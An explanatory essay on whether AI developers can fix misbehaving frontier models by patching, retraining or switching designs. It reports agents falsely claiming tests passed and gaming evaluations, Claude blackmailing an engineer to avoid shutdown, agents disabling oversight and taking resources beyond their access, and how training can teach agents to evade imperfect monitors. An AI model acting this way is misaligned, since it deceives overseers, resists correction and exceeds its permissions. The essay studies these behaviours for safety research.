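# Patching or replacing frontier AI models: whether developers can move to safer designs

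## What it means to patch, retrain or replace a model

A frontier AI model is a very large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network can write text and code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer. Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train and sell models at or near the highest current level of capability.

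Frontier AI models sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend, such as stating falsehoods, helping with dangerous requests, or deleting files that nobody asked them to delete. This behaviour comes from training, so developers can't fix it by correcting a faulty line of code. They can instead return to one of the stages that produced the model and change something there. Changing a late stage discards very little of the existing model, but going back to the beginning means training a new one.

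People who argue about "replacing" a model often have different stages in mind, so the stages need some explaining.

### How a frontier model is made

Engineers choose a network's structure before training it. They decide how many layers it has, how wide the layers are and how they connect, and then set its weights to random values. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, places the design of the architecture before training, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) starts from a chosen architecture with random parameters. Most leading models are transformers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. A transformer uses an "attention" mechanism to pick out the parts of the input that matter most for the part it is processing.

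The next stage is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict what follows in enormous amounts of text and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has most of the knowledge it will ever have but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. They show it examples of the behaviour they want (supervised fine-tuning) and reward its successful attempts at tasks (reinforcement learning).

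Frontier developers publish few details of these processes. The best-documented recent case is *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which describes six models and releases the data, code and saved weights from every stage. The team pretrained the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which used most of the computing power. It then trained the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, in a shorter stage called mid-training. For post-training, the team made five copies of the model and used reinforcement learning to specialise each in one area, such as search or tool use. It then merged the five sets of weights, which took a few minutes, and finished with supervised fine-tuning. Post-training took 13.3 days of running time, not counting data preparation and waits between runs.

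Each training stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so early choices constrain later ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning recipe that greatly improved reasoning in one family of open models, Qwen, but failed entirely in another, Llama. The guide attributes the difference to mid-training, where Qwen had already learned to correct itself, so reinforcement learning had a behavior to strengthen.

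Mid-training also makes it harder to say where the base model ends. During mid-training, K2-Horizon was still learning to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but its data already included records of AI agents at work. A model can therefore learn some of its behavior as an agent before post-training begins.

Last, the developer builds a product around the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes a *model*, such as GPT-5, from a *system*, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. A system also includes instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and permissions that limit which files and services it can use. A developer can change any of these without altering the weights.

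### Six responses to one fault

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent. A customer asks it to repair a billing program and run the tests, but the test server is down. The agent edits the code, runs no tests, and reports that they all passed. The developer finds in its logs that the agent makes this kind of false report in a few per cent of jobs where a tool fails.

The case is invented, but the fault is familiar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests at release, includes a test for it. On coding tasks that OpenAI picked to provoke false reports, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

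The developer has six possible responses, listed here roughly in order of how much each one discards:

1. Change the instructions, filters or tools around the model.
2. Roll back, which means withdrawing the faulty version and returning users to an earlier one.
3. Train the current model further.
4. Go back to the base model and repeat post-training.
5. Retrain from scratch, which means repeating pretraining to make a new base model, possibly with the same network design.
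6. Change the network or the training objective, and train from the beginning.

A patch is any change that corrects a fault while keeping the base model, such as new instructions, a new filter or further training. Repeated post-training is a borderline case, because the developer keeps the base model but would probably sell the result as a new version.

**The developer can change what surrounds the model** by adding a line to the standing instructions that tells it to list the tests it ran and report any tool that failed. The developer might also add a small program that compares the agent's final message with the log of commands and holds back any message that doesn't match. OpenAI already does something like the first. Its products carry a standard prompt against deceptive behaviour, which it left out of the tests just described to see how the models behave without it.

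The same system card also shows how much instructions can reduce a different fault. OpenAI put its models into realistic workplace software, with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions, and counted bad outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a bad outcome in 18.8% of cases, and in 8.0% when given a written policy on when to stop and ask the user. GPT-6 Astra produced one in 3.4% of cases without the policy and 3.0% with it. (OpenAI's label "base model" here means a run without the policy, not the pretrained network.) The policy more than halved the old model's rate, but the new model's rate was lower even without it. These are OpenAI's tests of its own products, on cases built to be hard, and they don't isolate which of the many differences between the two models made Astra safer.

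A patch can also be a learned prefix that no person could read. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) put a prefix the length of 50 tokens in front of the model's input. They tuned it until the model's answers resembled those of a safer model, without changing any of the original weights. The prefix added 0.003% to the number of parameters in Llama-2-7B, a small open model, and the method reduced toxic language and gender bias in several such models. It may not work on a frontier agent that invents test results, and it needs a safer model to copy, which the developer in the example may not have.

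**Rolling back.** If the false reports began with the newest version, the developer can put customers back on the previous one. This needs no new training, which is why it comes so early in the list, although customers lose whatever the newer version did better. It does little good if the older version had the same habit and nobody had looked. It is also unavailable to a developer that has let the public download its weights, because it cannot recall the copies. (Engineers also use "rollback" for rewinding an unfinished training run to an earlier save. The K2-Horizon team did that 40 times while pretraining its largest model, mostly after sudden jumps in the error. That is a different thing.)

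**Training further.** The developer continues training from the current weights on thousands of jobs with broken tools, rewarding honest reports and penalising false ones. The agent keeps all or nearly all of its other abilities. But a grader that reads only the final message will reward convincing messages even when they are false, which reinforces the original fault. Even good results don't show whether training has removed the habit of false reporting or only suppressed it, in which case it could return under other conditions.

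**Repeating post-training.** A developer might find that, during reinforcement learning, its grader gave high scores to jobs that ended with "all tests passed" whether or not the tests had run. It could then fix the grader and repeat post-training from the base model. The agent would lose everything the old post-training taught, including good habits it would have to learn again. If the mid-training data contained records of agents claiming to have run tests they never ran, the base model would already have the habit, and the developer would need to start from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on that data.

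**Retraining from scratch.** Suppose the trouble lies in the pretraining data, which include millions of work logs by older AI agents, many of them false. The developer filters those out, perhaps adds honest logs, and starts again from random weights. It keeps its code, chips, expertise and possibly the same network design, but discards the old base model and all the training built on it.

A developer preparing a new model can intervene at several stages of its training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes alignment improvements (changes to make the model act as intended) ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

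**Changing the network or the objective.** Finally, the developer might conclude that better data and grading will never be enough, because any system that learns by imitating text and collecting rewards will sometimes produce a pleasing report instead of a true one. It would then look for a network that works differently, or train the network on a different objective. Either change discards the base model and much of what the company knows about building and testing models of the old kind.

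The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes frontier developers, sorts developers' safeguards into those that keep dangerous abilities out of a model, those that shape its behaviour, those that detect misuse or misbehaviour, and those that restrict access. The Forum reports that developers currently rely more on measures that act after release than on experimental ways of limiting what a model can do, because they can apply and assess the post-release measures more reliably.

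### Three meanings of "safer architecture"

Advocates of a "safer architecture" may be asking for any of three very different things: a different network, a different training objective, or a different system around the same network.

A different network changes how the computation runs. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a looped language model, which sends its input through the same layers several times, four in this case. The researchers started from random weights, pretrained on 210 billion tokens, and then mid-trained on another 100 billion without changing the architecture. They were aiming for stable training and better reasoning, not safety, and a new network is not automatically safer. Smaller changes are much more common. K2-Horizon keeps the transformer and alters details, such as how some of the models rescale the numbers passing between layers. Neither project gives us reason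 to expect more honest reports from the billing agent.

A developer could change the training objective, which determines what training rewards, without changing the network's architecture. For example, a developer might train a transformer to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given the evidence, instead of training it to write what a person would write or a grader would approve. If asked whether the tests had passed, such a system would return a probability. Whether anyone can build one at frontier scale is a separate question.

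A developer can also change the software around a model without changing the network or its training. In the billing example, the developer could remove the agent's permission to mark tests as passed and have the test server fill in that field itself. The agent could then no longer file a false test result, though it might still write something false in its covering note.

People call a system "safe by design" if its structure or training should prevent a class of failure from the start, without later correction. The label fairly applies both to this last arrangement and to a network that takes years of research to invent, so you can't tell from the label alone how much a developer would have to give up.

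### Replacing a model and replacing a design

Frontier developers often replace their models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and it had planned another version for October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Less than a year earlier, Arif and colleagues had described one or two major releases a year as typical.

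But a new model name can mean almost any of the changes listed above. The model may be the old base model with new post-training, or a new base model with the same kind of network. Even when a version is cancelled, its base model may stay in use. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a short summary by Davis (2026), reports that OpenAI meant to keep using Astra's base model for research. The K2-Horizon team started from random weights, with new data and new training code, and still ended up with six transformers that learned by predicting the next token.

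A developer could retrain from scratch every few months for a decade without ever changing the design. Developers already replace their models, but frequent releases are not evidence either way about whether they can replace the design.

People take three positions on these questions. Those who favour repair think developers should keep the current design, correct faults as they find them, and make each new model safer than the last. Those who favour new designs think the current way of building models is itself the source of the danger, so developers should abandon it and build systems that are safe by design. Those in the middle think developers can keep the network architecture but should retrain the model from scratch on safer data, so that the worst behaviour never develops.

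## The case for repairing models and releasing better successors

Developers who favour repair argue that many faults come to light only once people use a model. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains why the company withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI admitted that its tests "won't catch everything". Developers are also unlikely to test for uses that are still rare, and OpenAI said people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it had seen much less of a year earlier.

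A developer can use what it learns from a fault in one model to improve the next. It can turn a complaint into a test, a set of training examples or a new grader. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic developed training methods in response to one of its models blackmailing people in a test, and applied them to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards.

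Developers would start with much less of this knowledge about a new design. Some of it would carry over, because a test for false reports works on any system that files reports, but the remedies might not. Kutasov and colleagues warn that even other companies' base models may respond differently to their methods, and a different kind of network is a bigger change. The new design would also have its own faults, which would be unknown at first. This is a good reason not to switch in a hurry, but a weaker reason never to switch, since transformers once had no track record either.

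### How a repair works

To repair a coding agent that reports tests it never ran, the developer first has to notice the fault. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) of the research organisation Transluce looked for this kind of fault in 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

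Asking a model what it did is not enough to detect cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put models through hacking exercises with fixed rules and asked them afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that the models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI instead relied on a second AI model to read the logs and on people to check transcripts by hand.

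Anthropic's staff next diagnose the problem by guessing at a cause and running experiments to test the guess. If they suspect one reinforcement learning environment, for example, they train with and without it and compare the results. They then try remedies, such as new training examples or a change in what the grader rewards, and judge each one on a test they have kept out of the training. If they trained on the test, the model could pass it without improving anywhere else.

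A fix can also break something that used to work, which engineers call a regression. OpenAI checks for this by running each candidate model through safety tests and standard sets of maths, coding and chat questions, and by having experienced staff talk to it. If the model passes, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old version before releasing it to everyone.

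Developers can skip most of these steps if a new instruction will do. Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode tested this on 22 frontier models with 23 hacking exercises (*Every Model Cheats*, 2026). The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed exercises by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Some cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure.

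### Patching with a learned prefix

The learned prefix of Arif and colleagues falls between an instruction and retraining. A language model first converts each token of its input into a long list of numbers. An ordinary instruction can only use the lists for real tokens, but training can set the numbers in a learned prefix freely, about 200,000 of them for Llama-2-7B.

Call the faulty model $M$, the safer model $M'$ and the prefix $P$. In the first stage of training, the researchers collect the answers of $M'$ to a set of prompts and adjust $P$ until $M$, with the prefix in front of its input, is likely to give the same answers. The second stage uses pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$: a preferred one, $y_w$, from $M'$ and a rejected one, $y_l$, from $M$. Training then adjusts $P$ to increase

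$$r = \log\frac{\pi_{M+P}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_M(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{M+P}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_M(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that a model gives to an answer. The value of $r$ goes up when the prefix makes the safe answer more likely, or the unsafe one less likely, than it was without the prefix. The researchers threw out pairs in which the two answers were about equally bad, or in which the "safe" one wasn't safe. They needed both stages, because the first alone gave fluent text with little gain in safety and the second alone made the text worse.

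On Llama-2-7B, the prefix reduced toxicity by 69.23%. LoRA, a standard method that adds small trainable matrices inside the network, reduced it by 73.08%, but it added about 200 times as many parameters and slowed the model by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the prefix. The prefix file is small enough that a vendor could send it to every customer in an afternoon.

Repairing a second fault can undo some or all of the first repair. On a set of difficult prompts, the toxicity patch cut the model's toxic rate from 100% to 43%. When Arif and colleagues made a separate patch for gender bias and averaged the two, the toxic rate went back to 100%. The best compromise came from training the toxicity patch further on bias while mixing in some of the old toxicity examples. That nearly eliminated gender bias on one measure, but the toxic rate rose to 58%. This experiment involved only two faults in a small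 model, whereas a frontier developer has a great many to correct at once. The researchers present the method as a bridge between major releases, to be used alongside full safety training.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI began sending out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode.

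A few days later, OpenAI reported that the update had combined several changes, each of which had looked like an improvement when tested separately. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thought users' ratings probably added to the flattery, because people sometimes prefer to be agreed with.

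Supporters of repair can point out that OpenAI reversed the fault within a week, without needing a new base model or a new design. OpenAI traced the fault to post-training and said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and let behavioural problems block a launch.

But the episode also exposes a weakness in learning from users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Users' approval had helped cause the fault, and it then contributed to the decision to release the model. Neither of OpenAI's statements gives a rate of flattery before or after, so the case is better evidence of how quickly a developer can roll back a model than of how well a repair works.

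### How Anthropic trained blackmail out of Claude

Anthropic has published many more figures on its repair. In the blackmail test, a model working as an email agent for a fictional organisation reads that an employee named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him up to 96% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work by Kutasov and colleagues, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero.

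The researchers concluded that the model blackmailed mainly because post-training had failed to stop it, not because post-training had taught it to. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat, with no examples of an agent using tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

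The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well, but its average rate of bad behaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only fell from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of these examples, totalling 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

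They then got the same result with 3 million tokens of quite different data, conversations in which a *user* has an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice but takes no actions. An earlier version of Claude wrote the answers and then rewrote them to fit the company's constitution, its written account of how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. The model trained on this advice also did better than the others in a broader audit of its behaviour, which is consistent with it having learned something general.

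In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a small model, similar improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The zeros for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 mean less than the later ones, because Anthropic had trained both models on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic did not train the models from Opus 4.5 onwards on such scenarios, but they may well have read about the blackmail test, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The researchers ruled this out for their experimental models by choosing ones that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the test.

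The experiments are stronger evidence than the production scores. The team trained the same model, or the same base model, on different data and got very different behaviour, so neither a new network nor new pretraining can explain the difference.

### Cheating rates across leading models

The security company Gray Swan offers a broader comparison by testing models from many developers on the same tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary work. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results, and the table combines both sets of results.

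| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide enough (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5) that the order of the top few models means little, but they don't explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

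Supporters of repair see this as the best evidence that training matters more than network design. If these models are transformers, as most leading models are, then models with the same broad design range from almost never cheating to cheating most of the time. Cheating rates also differ a lot within a single company. Anthropic's fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 models all scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash.

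AISI reached a similar view from its hacking exercises. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, and more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others. AISI inferred that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially affect how much a model cheats.

Neither comparison isolates training, however. Gray Swan lists the OpenAI and Gemini 4 models in the table as having closed weights, so outsiders can't inspect the networks. Two transformers can differ in size, how they handle attention and much else, and Google's Flash models have traditionally been its smaller, faster ones. The models also differ in their pretraining data, so someone who wants to retrain from scratch on safer data could cite the same table. The table also doesn't include a system with a radically different design, which might have done better still. Comparing the effects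 of training and design would require varying both, for instance by training two kinds of network on the same data with the same rewards. The table does make it hard to believe that transformers must cheat at some fixed, high rate.

A low score also applies only to the conditions of the test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models, in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. A company that runs agents in teams can't assume that a rate of 0.8% will hold.

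### Faults that nobody has found yet

Critics object that developers can repair only faults that someone has discovered, and that the faulty model stays in use in the meantime. Slater (2025) argues in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* that when someone invents a new attack on a model's safeguards, the system stays vulnerable until people write and release a patch.

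Slater's own solution is to automate the patching. A second AI model checks each response before the user sees it, blocks any harmful ones, and has a third model write a new filter rule to catch similar requests. Slater tested this on an unprotected 7-billion-parameter model with 520 hostile prompts, and it reduced the share of successful attacks to 0.27%. The new rules alone stopped 68.5% of attacks in a separate set they had not been written for. This shortens the delay, but only for faults that the checking model can recognise in a single response. It might not catch the billing agent, whose false report looks just like a true one.

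Developers have two better replies. One is that they can look for faults before the public finds them. After Anthropic had dealt with blackmail by its models, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues searched simulated workplaces for other failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four more kinds in newer models from several companies, including secret changes to code and help with fraud. Critics can fairly take this as proof that fixing one fault leaves others in place, but Lynch and colleagues see the failures as early warnings that developers can study and correct before giving agents more authority.

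The other reply is that a good repair improves more than the behaviour that prompted it. The advice conversations reduced blackmail even though they never mentioned it, and they also improved behaviour in the broader audit. But Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Claude Opus 5, which came after the blackmail repair, still cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs.

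Both replies depend on developers finding the serious faults while the harm from mistakes is still tolerable. Anthropic says models are not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic. It also says its audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

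## The case for abandoning the current design

Some of the most prominent AI researchers doubt that developers will always find serious faults in time, and they want companies to build a different kind of system.

Three of these researchers object to the current design for different reasons, though people often quote them as if they agreed. A developer could fully satisfy one of them without satisfying the other two. Yoshua Bengio, whose work on deep learning helped make today's models possible, criticizes the objectives that developers train models on. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that nobody understands the models well enough to vouch for them. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, objects to the language model itself, which builds its answers one token at a time.

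### Bengio's argument

Bengio set out his account in September 2026, after several months in which AI agents had escaped their containment and launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The argument of *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* runs roughly as follows:

1. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and the patterns it learns carry those goals with them.
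2. Reinforcement learning then makes the model goal-seeking, meaning that it selects actions for their effects.
3. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful steps towards almost any goal.
4. A larger model, trained for longer, searches better for actions that score well, including ones that work by flattering or deceiving its raters.

If all four steps are true, more reward and punishment won't fix the problem, because training against a bad behaviour changes which actions score well, but the model still searches for whatever scores well. Bengio presents the steps as hypotheses and says he uses words like "seek" as shorthand for how the systems behave, without making any claim about consciousness.

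The argument predates the incidents. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann warned that systems trained like the most capable models of the day could learn to seek power and to deceive in order to get higher reward. Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time.

### Whether imitation gives a model goals

Anthropic's own diagnosis of blackmail, that Claude had fallen back on stories about AIs, supports the first step.

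Russell told the US Senate much the same in July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, he described each human goal as a "mode" of writing that a language model can learn, much as it learns separate languages. His example was Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft built on an early version of GPT-4, which urged a journalist at length to leave his wife. He suggested that something in the conversation had activated a "marry me" mode.

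But Russell also pointed out that these goals need not be consistent. The same model might persuade one user that global warming is a grave threat and another that it is a hoax. Imitation is therefore a poor explanation for any lasting drive, because a model that can write like millions of people has picked up many goals, and the conversation determines which one appears.

Bengio's case therefore depends mainly on reinforcement learning. LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, argues that pretraining gives a model the beginnings of goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified, and that reinforcement learning develops it. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* calls this behaviour "implicit agency". It contrasts this with explicit agency, where engineers run a model in a visible loop that prompts it to keep acting until the task is done.

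### What reinforcement learning teaches

Rewards can produce behaviour that nobody wanted. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, from December 2016, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets for points, and never finished the race. This was before the transformer was published, so the fault can't be unique to transformers.

OpenAI reports that partly trained versions of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it adjusts its behaviour to what it believes a grader rewards.

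Researchers disagree about how much reward hacking reveals about a model's goals. *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* argues that OpenAI's o3 probably would not tamper with its own reward signal if it could. On this view, o3 is trying to "solve the task", in a sense loose enough to include tampering with test code, and only in certain kinds of coding work. The paper adds that reinforcement learning could still become unsafe if the trend continues. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists several goals that training might instil, including the ones developers intended. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute attributes the recent incidents to the old problem of systems finding unexpected shortcuts. The Scientific American article that quotes her notes that agents can cause damage without an independent agenda.

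One experiment counts against the idea that models have a deep drive to score well. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave seven models a coding task in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five cheated in 88% of runs, while two Claude models followed the specification without being told to. The researchers then added one sentence saying which instruction had priority. No model cheated in the next 280 runs, and in 279 of them the model left the test failing and reported the conflict.

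If the five models had cared only about passing the test, one sentence should not have stopped them from cheating. Confusion about priorities explains the result at least as well. Bengio could fairly answer that the models cheated until someone anticipated the conflict, and that nobody can anticipate every conflict an agent will meet in a week's work.

### Self-preservation and control

The third step is easy to accept in the abstract. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. It is harder to show that current models act to preserve themselves because they have worked out that their goals require it, rather than because they are copying stories in which machines fight for survival. Bengio thinks both may contribute.

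Much of the evidence comes from staged tests. In one test LawZero cites, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs" and then put obstacles in their way. Some of the models disabled their oversight. LawZero concedes that the tests had contrived elements and that a Claude model stopped blackmailing when the experimenters told it to put ethical principles first.

Its best answer is a case from ordinary operations. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported in December 2025 that one of their agents had opened a connection through the company's firewall and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency before security staff caught it. The case is good evidence that a real agent can take resources it wasn't given, but weak evidence about why, since a shortcut learned in training could produce the same behavior.

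### Why a heavier penalty may not help

The obvious remedy is to punish violations. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In a simple version, let $R$ be the reward for success, $p_v$ and $p_s$ the chances of success with and without the violation, $d$ the chance of detection and $L$ the penalty. Breaking the rule pays whenever

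$$p_v R - dL > p_s R$$

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 2 if a monitor catches it breaking a rule. It succeeds 90% of the time if it breaks the rule and 60% if it doesn't. If the monitor catches 10% of violations, the expected reward is 0.7 for breaking the rule and 0.6 for obeying it. If the monitor catches 20%, the expected reward for breaking the rule falls to 0.5, so the agent does better by obeying.

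So better monitoring helps, but Baum worries that $d$ won't stay fixed, because further training can also teach the agent to evade the monitor. An agent that can distinguish safety training from ordinary tasks may also learn to obey the rules only during safety training.

By this arithmetic, raising $L$ should also work, but a common training method, GRPO, limits its effect. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's spread. A huge penalty increases both the difference and the spread, so most of its effect cancels out. If one attempt in a group of eight breaks a rule and the other seven earn the same reward, the violation gets a score of $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.6, however large the penalty. *TAP* (2026) tested this by multiplying the negative rewards by four and by eight.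 Most runs in the risky setting still ended in a violation, and the agent rarely checked before it acted.

*TAP* complicates Bengio's argument because it keeps the model and changes the post-training objective to give more weight to the worst outcomes and less to the average. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) also found an alternative to punishment in simulations. When researchers rewarded honest reporting before introducing the penalty, 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reporting. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* is much more pessimistic about training, but it too blames a particular kind of reward. If a reward depends only on outward behaviour, punishing an AI for lying looks the same in training as punishing it for getting caught.

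If Bengio's fourth step is right, problems should also grow with capability, but the evidence so far is mixed. AISI found no consistent link between capability and cheating. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 model versions on a task that deliberately conflicted with the rules. The overall cheating rate was 64.4%, but later versions were more likely to tell the user about the faulty test, and Claude Opus 5 did so in every report. If models were simply getting better at fooling their raters, later versions should have disclosed the fault less often.

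This doesn't refute Bengio, who is mainly worried about severity. A stronger model might misbehave less often but do far more harm when it does.

### Whether the argument condemns the network

Bengio's argument is mostly about training rather than network architecture. None of its four steps involves a transformer, and the same objection would apply to any network trained to imitate people and collect rewards. Bengio says that a "different training framework", along with effective governance, could correct the problem. He thinks developers could keep most of their present techniques and data.

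Moving to a safer design would not be a small change. Bengio objects to imitation as well as to reinforcement learning for agents, so the base model is also suspect. Going back to it and repeating post-training with better rewards would address only the reinforcement learning. LawZero concludes that "a patch is not the right solution" and proposes a system that learns to estimate whether statements are true, which a developer would have to train from the beginning.

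The first half of the argument, that present training tends to produce goal-seeking behaviour nobody specified, is plausible and supported by some good evidence. The second half, that developers cannot train this behaviour out or direct it harmlessly, is much less secure. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, takes the opposite view and sketches how developers might shape an AI's motivations well enough to prevent it from going rogue even where it would succeed. His first step is to make the AI follow instructions in situations where it could do no great harm. The hard part is showing that this good behaviour carries over to situations where the AI could do great harm.

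### Russell's argument from guarantees

Russell shares Bengio's worry about imitation, but he also has a separate argument that would hold even if models had no goals. He told the Senate that for most of its history, AI resembled aeronautics or nuclear engineering. Engineers built systems from parts they understood and could usually predict what a change would do. That changed with deep learning, because the contents of a trained network are largely impossible to understand, even for someone who has the weights and can inspect them.

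Good performance can hide serious weaknesses. Russell's group studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player and found that an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play.

In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), a talk to safety researchers, Russell criticised AI companies for saying they cannot comply with any rule that requires a high-confidence statement about safety. He argued that they have only themselves to blame, because they chose a technology about which nobody can make such statements. He compared them to an imaginary aviation industry that bred ever larger birds instead of building aeroplanes, then lobbied against the regulator when the birds ate the passengers.

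He wants developers to show that a system will not cross certain red lines, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. He doesn't ask for proof that the system is "safe" because he considers that too vague to prove.

The comparison with aircraft is fair in that regulators expect manufacturers to justify a design before it carries passengers. It is less fair about testing, because Russell wants systems built so soundly that they need none, while aircraft makers test constantly and still change their designs after accidents. Developers can also get some assurance from the parts around an opaque model. Russell's example is AlphaGo, which combined a conventional search with neural networks that judged the moves. In the billing example, a test server that fills in the results field itself gives a firm guarantee about that field, whatever the agent does.

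Bengio's design would also struggle to meet Russell's standard. A network that estimates probabilities would be just as hard to interpret as one that writes text, so any assurance of its safety would have to come from a mathematical argument about its training. Such an argument assumes that training succeeds, but real training only approximates its objective.

### LeCun's objection to language models

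LeCun's complaint is about how language models produce their output. In talks from 2023 onwards he has argued that a model which writes one token after another will drift away from the right answer. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course, and errors are independent and permanent, then the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct is

$$(1-e)^n$$

With one error per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 5,000-token answer has less than a 1% chance. LeCun concluded that developers could not make such models reliably truthful or controllable without a major redesign.

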